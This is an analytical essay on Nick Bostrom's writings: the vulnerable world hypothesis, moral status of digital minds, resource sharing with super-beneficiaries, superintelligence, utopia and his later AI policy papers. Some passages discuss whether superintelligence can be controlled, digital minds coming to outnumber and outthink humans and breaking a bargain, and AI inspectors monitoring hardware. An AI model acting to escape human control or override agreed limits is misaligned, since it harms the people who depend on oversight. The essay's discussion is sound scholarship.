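The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in the way Bostrom's paper might lead people to fear. He had not seen a data series showing that guns, germs, poisons or computer hacking let small groups do ever more damage, though many people warn of such a trend. He also worries about basing policy on extreme and very unlikely scenarios, just as lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law". Bostrom's argument does not depend on a steady trend, since one sudden discovery would be enough. But without a trend or any other measure, nobody can say how likely such a discovery is, and Bostrom accepts that the strength of his case depends on that probability.

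The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks there is a better option. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he proposes mapping possible technologies in advance so that researchers can locate the black balls in the urn and avoid them. Bostrom goes some way towards this when he suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour. But a detailed map of black balls would also help the people it is meant to guard against, which is Szilard's dilemma on a larger scale.

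Ćirković's other point is a stronger objection to the panopticon. Bostrom treats the apocalyptic residual mostly as a fixed result of human variety, but Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule helps create it. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade Earth. If Ćirković is right, mass surveillance would produce some of the people it is meant to catch. A novel is weak evidence for the size of this effect, but totalitarian rule plausibly does add to the residual, and by Bostrom's reasoning even a few more such people could matter.

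The hardest problem is that a system built to prevent a disaster that kills 15% of the population could bring about a worse one. Bostrom concedes that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress". By his own classification, such a regime would be an existential catastrophe if it never ended, whereas humanity could recover from losing 15% of its population.

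Bostrom's partial answer is that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a cruder one begun in panic after an attack, and that the system could require permission from several independent bodies before anyone used it. He leaves open whether such safeguards would work in practice.

MacAskill and Assadi's example gives a rough test. A world government that makes the whole future 5% less valuable is worth having only if it reduces extinction risk by more than five percentage points. Bostrom does not estimate either the loss of value or the reduction in risk.

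## The recordings on machine minds, superintelligence and utopia

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom counts people simulated on a computer as people. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) explains when a machine would deserve to be counted as a person. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom work out how much such machines could claim from humans. In *Letter from Utopia* (2008), Bostrom imagines humans turning into something far beyond human.

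### Algorithms that make decisions about people

Bostrom and Yudkowsky begin with a bank that uses machine learning to decide which mortgage applications to recommend. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that it hides applicants' race from the algorithm. But its approval rate for black applicants keeps falling, and in a test with ten equally qualified people, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, perhaps nobody can find out why. If it is a decision tree, which is a readable series of questions, an auditor might discover that it uses addresses in poor areas.

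"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" argues that an algorithm that takes over a job with social consequences should meet the standards people expect of a human in that job. People should be able to see why it made a decision, and auditors should be able to check it. It should be predictable, just as courts follow precedent partly so that citizens can plan their lives. It should resist manipulation, for instance by a smuggler who puts an odd shape next to a pistol to fool a luggage scanner. Someone should be responsible for its mistakes, because officials who already use procedures to avoid blame could avoid it even more easily by using a machine. The paper's list of criteria ends with "a tendency to not make innocent victims scream with helpless frustration".

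Bostrom and Yudkowsky don't rank these standards or discuss conflicts between them. For example, a bank that publishes its exact scoring rules is transparent, but it also shows applicants how to cheat.

### When a machine would matter morally

A being has moral status if it counts in its own right, so that some ways of treating it would wrong it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky discuss two common grounds for moral status, sentience and sapience. Sentience is the capacity for experiences such as pain, and sapience is a set of higher abilities such as self-awareness and responding to reasons. A sentient AI would have at least some moral status, as a mouse does. If it also had the sapience of a normal adult, it would have the same moral status as a human.

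They then propose two principles of non-discrimination. Both apply to a pair of beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience:

- Substrate: the two have the same moral status even if one runs on silicon and the other on neurons.
- Ontogeny: the two have the same moral status even if they came into existence in different ways, for example if somebody designed one of them.

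They compare rejecting the substrate principle to racism. Bostrom had already made the comparison in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (2001), where he called the prejudice "carbon-chauvinism". In support of the ontogeny principle, they point out that even most people who oppose human cloning accept that a cloned baby would have the same moral status as any other. Creators can still have special duties to the minds they make, as parents have to their own children.

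Many philosophers doubt that software can be conscious. In John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment, a man follows written rules for answering questions in Chinese. His answers are perfect, but he understands none of them, and Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. If he were right, the two principles would still hold, but they would never apply to a computer, because they apply only when two beings have the same experience.

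Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, reject Searle's view and state that a computer running the right processes could be conscious. For the argument, they refer readers to the philosopher David Chalmers, who imagines replacing a brain's neurons one by one with chips that do the same job. The person's behaviour never changes, so it would be strange if their experience faded without their being able to notice. This is a fairly good reason to think that a detailed copy of a brain would be conscious, but a much weaker one for an AI with a different design, since no series of small replacements leads from a brain to that AI.

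Bostrom and Shulman also accept a possible exception to the substrate principle. On some theories, relationships affect moral status, so a pet counts for more than a similar wild animal. Two identical minds could then differ in status because of their ties to others.

Even people who accept both principles would face new questions. Suppose a court sentences an uploaded mind, a human mind copied onto a computer, to four years in prison, and the mind runs a thousand times faster than a brain. The prisoner would experience four calendar years as 4,000 years, but would get through four years of experienced time in about a day and a half. Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest that experienced time is what counts, though they say they are stating this principle without arguing for it.

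### Building something more ethical than its builders

The recording's last main chapter is about superintelligence. It starts with I. J. Good's 1965 idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI designs a smarter successor, which designs a smarter one still. Speed alone could make a huge difference, since a mind running a million times faster than a human's would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds.

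The inventor Ray Kurzweil has claimed that nobody can control intelligence, since a clever enough mind will get around any barrier. Bostrom and Yudkowsky answer that an AI able to rewrite itself would not necessarily want to become hostile. Gandhi would have refused a pill that made him want to kill people, because he didn't want people to die. Similarly, an AI would probably keep its original goals.

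That is reassuring only if the original goals are good, as the paper shows with a second example. Suppose Archimedes had built a lasting artificial mind with the moral code of ancient Greece, which accepted slavery. Its stability would have been a disaster. Random changes to its values would not have helped, because most would have been foolish. People today probably have moral blind spots too, so an AI with a polished version of present-day ethics would repeat Archimedes' mistake.

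"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" calls for an AI that could come to recognise later ethics as progress even though its builder could not. The paper describes the problem well but offers no method for solving it. It also assumes that moral progress exists. A sceptic could say that modern values look like progress only because modern people hold them, in which case an AI built by Archimedes would have no moral progress to discover.

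*Predictions from Philosophy?* and *The Transhumanist FAQ* also discuss superintelligence. Radio Bostrom's outline of the FAQ includes the question of whether superintelligent machines would threaten unenhanced humans. *What is a Singleton?* discusses a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which could be a world government or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom hypothesizes that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton.

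### Minds that gain more from the same resources

The philosopher Robert Nozick once embarrassed utilitarians with the "utility monster", a creature that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to demand them. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could make the monster real. They prefer the politer term "super-beneficiary", for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. A "super-patient" is a being whose moral status is itself higher than a human's. They describe nine ways to produce super-beneficiaries:

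| Route | How it works |
|---|---|
| Reproduction | Software can copy itself as fast as hardware allows |
| Cost of living | Digital minds need no food, housing or medical care |
| Subjective speed | A fast mind fits thousands of years of experience into one |
| Hedonic skew | Designers remove boredom and needless pain, so more of life is pleasant |
| Hedonic range | Pleasures are stronger than any a human brain can produce |
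| Inexpensive preferences | The mind wants easy things, such as that at least fourteen stars exist |
| Preference strength | The mind wants things more strongly than humans can |
| Objective goods | The mind has superhuman knowledge, virtue, friendship or achievement |
| Mind scale | A much larger or smaller mind gets more wellbeing from the same resources |

Lower living costs matter on almost any theory of wellbeing. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. The case for stronger pleasures is more speculative and rests on an evolutionary argument. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much, so natural selection would tend to favor pain that is more intense than pleasure. Engineers designing digital minds would not have to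 follow that pattern.

Choices alone cannot show that one mind's preference is stronger than another's. If a function *u* describes what someone would choose, then *au* + *b* describes the same choices for any positive *a*, so every value of *u* could be multiplied by a million without changing the behaviour it describes.

A post on the EA Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, criticises the first item in the table because the definition is about individuals, and fast copying makes more minds without making any single one better at using resources. The criticism is right about the term, although the paper's abstract distinguishes benefits to a large group from benefits to an exceptional individual. The difference matters in practice because limits on copying would deal with a population explosion but not with one mind with enormous needs.

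### Dividing resources between humans and machines

Ordinary political principles could become dangerous for humans in a world with many machine minds. Under one person, one vote, whoever could afford the most copies of a loyal mind would win every election. An equal basic income would either run out of funding or fall below what a human needs to live.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar concludes that people have a moral reason not to create beings with such strong claims. Shulman and Bostrom consider one way to defend this, the person-affecting view that Bostrom discusses in *Astronomical Waste*. They point out that on a strict version of this view, people have duties only to those who already exist, so nobody has any reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. That is a good argument against the strict view, but it doesn't resolve Agar's worry, because someone can care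 about future people and still oppose creating beings who would be entitled to everything humans have.

The paper's better answer is a compromise. It compares three policies:

- A: humans get all the resources.
- B: super-beneficiaries get all the resources.
- C: super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

For someone who wants to maximize total wellbeing, C is about 99.99% as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that for ordinary humans C may be at least 90% as good as A, because digital minds would create so much wealth. Both sides therefore lose little by agreeing on C, but each would lose nearly everything if the other got its first choice.

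They don't show how they arrived at 90%. Suppose the world becomes a million times richer, so that humanity's 0.01% is worth a hundred times all of today's wealth. If every doubling of wealth improves life by the same amount, people get only a third of the improvement they would get under A. If every doubling helps half as much as the one before, they get 99% of it. The second assumption seems more accurate for food, housing and health. It is less plausible for people who want to speed up their own minds or live for millions of years, since they could use far more wealth.

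Keeping the bargain would be harder than making it, because machines would soon outnumber and outthink humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to protect humanity's share. This looks like manufacturing consent, and many people would object to designing a child's loyalties in the same way. They reply that a programmer has to give an AI some preferences, while a child has a natural starting point. A well-designed AI might also not feel torn, unlike a person whose built-in loyalty conflicts with other desires.

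Neither reply addresses the designers' self-interest. The designers would choose the preferences for their own benefit, and a bargain can be bad for a mind even if the mind is content with it.

### What *Propositions* adds

Bostrom and Shulman partly accept this in *Propositions*. They write that an AI's informed consent does not reliably protect it when someone has engineered that consent, and that compliant minds could copy themselves into a huge exploited underclass. They also warn against making minds that would probably suffer, even ones designed to be glad they exist.

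They make all their claims tentatively, and the details below come from the 2023 version, not the draft in the recording. They list three possible minimums for humanity's share of resources and say that the case gets weaker as the share gets bigger. The smallest is a fantastically good life for everyone. The next is a quadrillionth of the accessible universe for each person, or 0.0008% in total for eight billion people. The largest is about 10% for humanity as a whole, a thousand times its share under policy C.

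"Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society" recommends that the largest AI companies give somebody the job of representing the interests of digital minds. It also recommends that companies store enough information to reconstruct their most advanced systems later, in case those systems turn out to deserve better treatment. Companies might spend around 0.1% of the cost of running the systems on this storage.

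Somebody could torture or enslave a digital mind on a private computer without anyone else knowing, so Bostrom and Shulman want society to be able to monitor any hardware that could run one. An AI inspector might search a machine, report only whether it had found a crime, and then erase its own memory of everything else. That would be less intrusive than the freedom tags in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, provided everyone could trust the inspector.

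In 2011, Bostrom and Yudkowsky reported wide agreement that the AI systems of the time had no moral status. By 2023, Bostrom and Shulman thought it "not obvious" whether existing systems were conscious to some degree. Their main example is GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and their description of existing AI as capable of only rudimentary planning and abstract thought is now out of date.

In *The Interests of Digital Minds* (2018), Bostrom wrote that the subject was still outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people will discuss seriously in public. Others have also taken up the subject. Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025* reviews a year of research, funding and media coverage on it.

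### A letter from the future and a dragon

*Letter from Utopia* begins "Dear Human" and is signed "Your Possible Future Self". The writer lives in bliss and asks the reader to make that life real. He reminds the reader of the best moment of their life, then says that moment is no closer to his own life than the word "sun" written in yellow ink is to the sun.

He urges three transformations. The first is to secure life by defeating disease and ageing and eventually moving the mind to something more durable than a body. The second is to expand cognition beyond that of any human genius and add abilities that nobody has yet, much like gaining an ear for a new kind of music. The third is to raise wellbeing by removing the roots of suffering in the brain and making far greater pleasures possible.

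Bostrom has the writer warn that he has no blueprint or timetable, and that he fears the pursuit of utopia will bring out the worst in people. The writer also advises them to engineer their emotions sparingly until they are wise enough, because every emotion has a function.

*The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* also uses fiction to argue for longer lives. A dragon, which stands for ageing, eats thousands of people every day. Over the centuries, people organise the delivery of victims efficiently and tell themselves that the arrangement is natural. They eventually build a missile and kill the dragon, and the king regrets that they didn't start sooner. A listener who finds the people's excuses absurd has to explain why similar excuses are acceptable for ageing.

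The fable is the better argument because listeners can test its comparison of ageing to a dragon. They might object, for instance, that killing a dragon leaves society much as it was, while ending ageing would change families, careers and the size of the population. The letter offers little to test because it relies on a witness Bostrom invented, who says his happiness is beyond words. But it gives a better idea of what people might want long lives for, which the fable says little about.

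The bioethicist Andy Miah answered the letter with one of his own, *Letter to Utopia, v1.0* (Miah, 2007). He thanks posthumanity for writing and worries that his reply might make it less likely to come into being.

A reader might also doubt the signature, since it is hard to see how a writer who has read every library and has feelings no human can imagine is still the reader. Bostrom has him reply that the change can be as gradual as growing from a baby into an adult. But gradual changes can still add up to someone completely different, and most adults remember nothing of being a baby. The comparison also offers the letter some support, since few people would call it a loss that the baby they once were is gone.

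Bostrom's later work is divided on whether a person would survive radical mental change. Shulman and Bostrom concede that radical changes to human psychology could destroy personal identity, and give this as a reason why new digital minds might reach great happiness more easily than humans. In *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman claim that a person could survive as a computer emulation of their brain, much as people survive a coma. That claim would cover copying a mind as it is, but the letter asks people to change their minds enormously.

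According to Bostrom's homepage, another paper, *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, argues that some posthuman lives would be extremely worthwhile and, separately, that becoming posthuman could be good for humans. The first claim could still be true if identity doesn't survive the change, but the letter would then be a request to create somebody else and would no longer appeal to the reader's self-interest.

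### Bostrom's later views on AI

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom suggests that a "cosmic host" of powerful beings, such as advanced civilisations elsewhere, may already have set norms for the universe. He argues that humans may have both moral and selfish reasons to build a superintelligence that respects those norms, even where they conflict with human ones.

His 2025 working paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* is more practical. It proposes that private companies develop human-level AI under rules set by a government, with shares open to investors worldwide. This would be one way to spread the gains, as *Propositions* recommends, although people with no savings would get little from it directly.

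In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom argues against Yudkowsky, his former co-author. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had called for a global ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, since about 170,000 people die every day. He makes the same argument in the dragon fable, where people keep dying until a missile kills the dragon, but here superintelligence takes the missile's place.

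Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a risky operation. Waiting for a better surgeon may make sense, but the patient could die in the meantime. In many of his models, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The best delay is longer if people care less about benefits in the distant future, because the extra centuries of life then count for less.

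In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom says the paper argues for accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. That label fits Bostrom's advice to develop the technology quickly better than his advice to pause before deployment. Bostrom's homepage still carries Haggstrom's praise for *Superintelligence*.

The paper leaves out future generations. In his forum post about it, Bostrom stresses that other factors matter too and that his planned analysis of existential risk "might never get done". The paper also leaves out digital minds with moral status, which he counts among several considerations too "arcane" to include.
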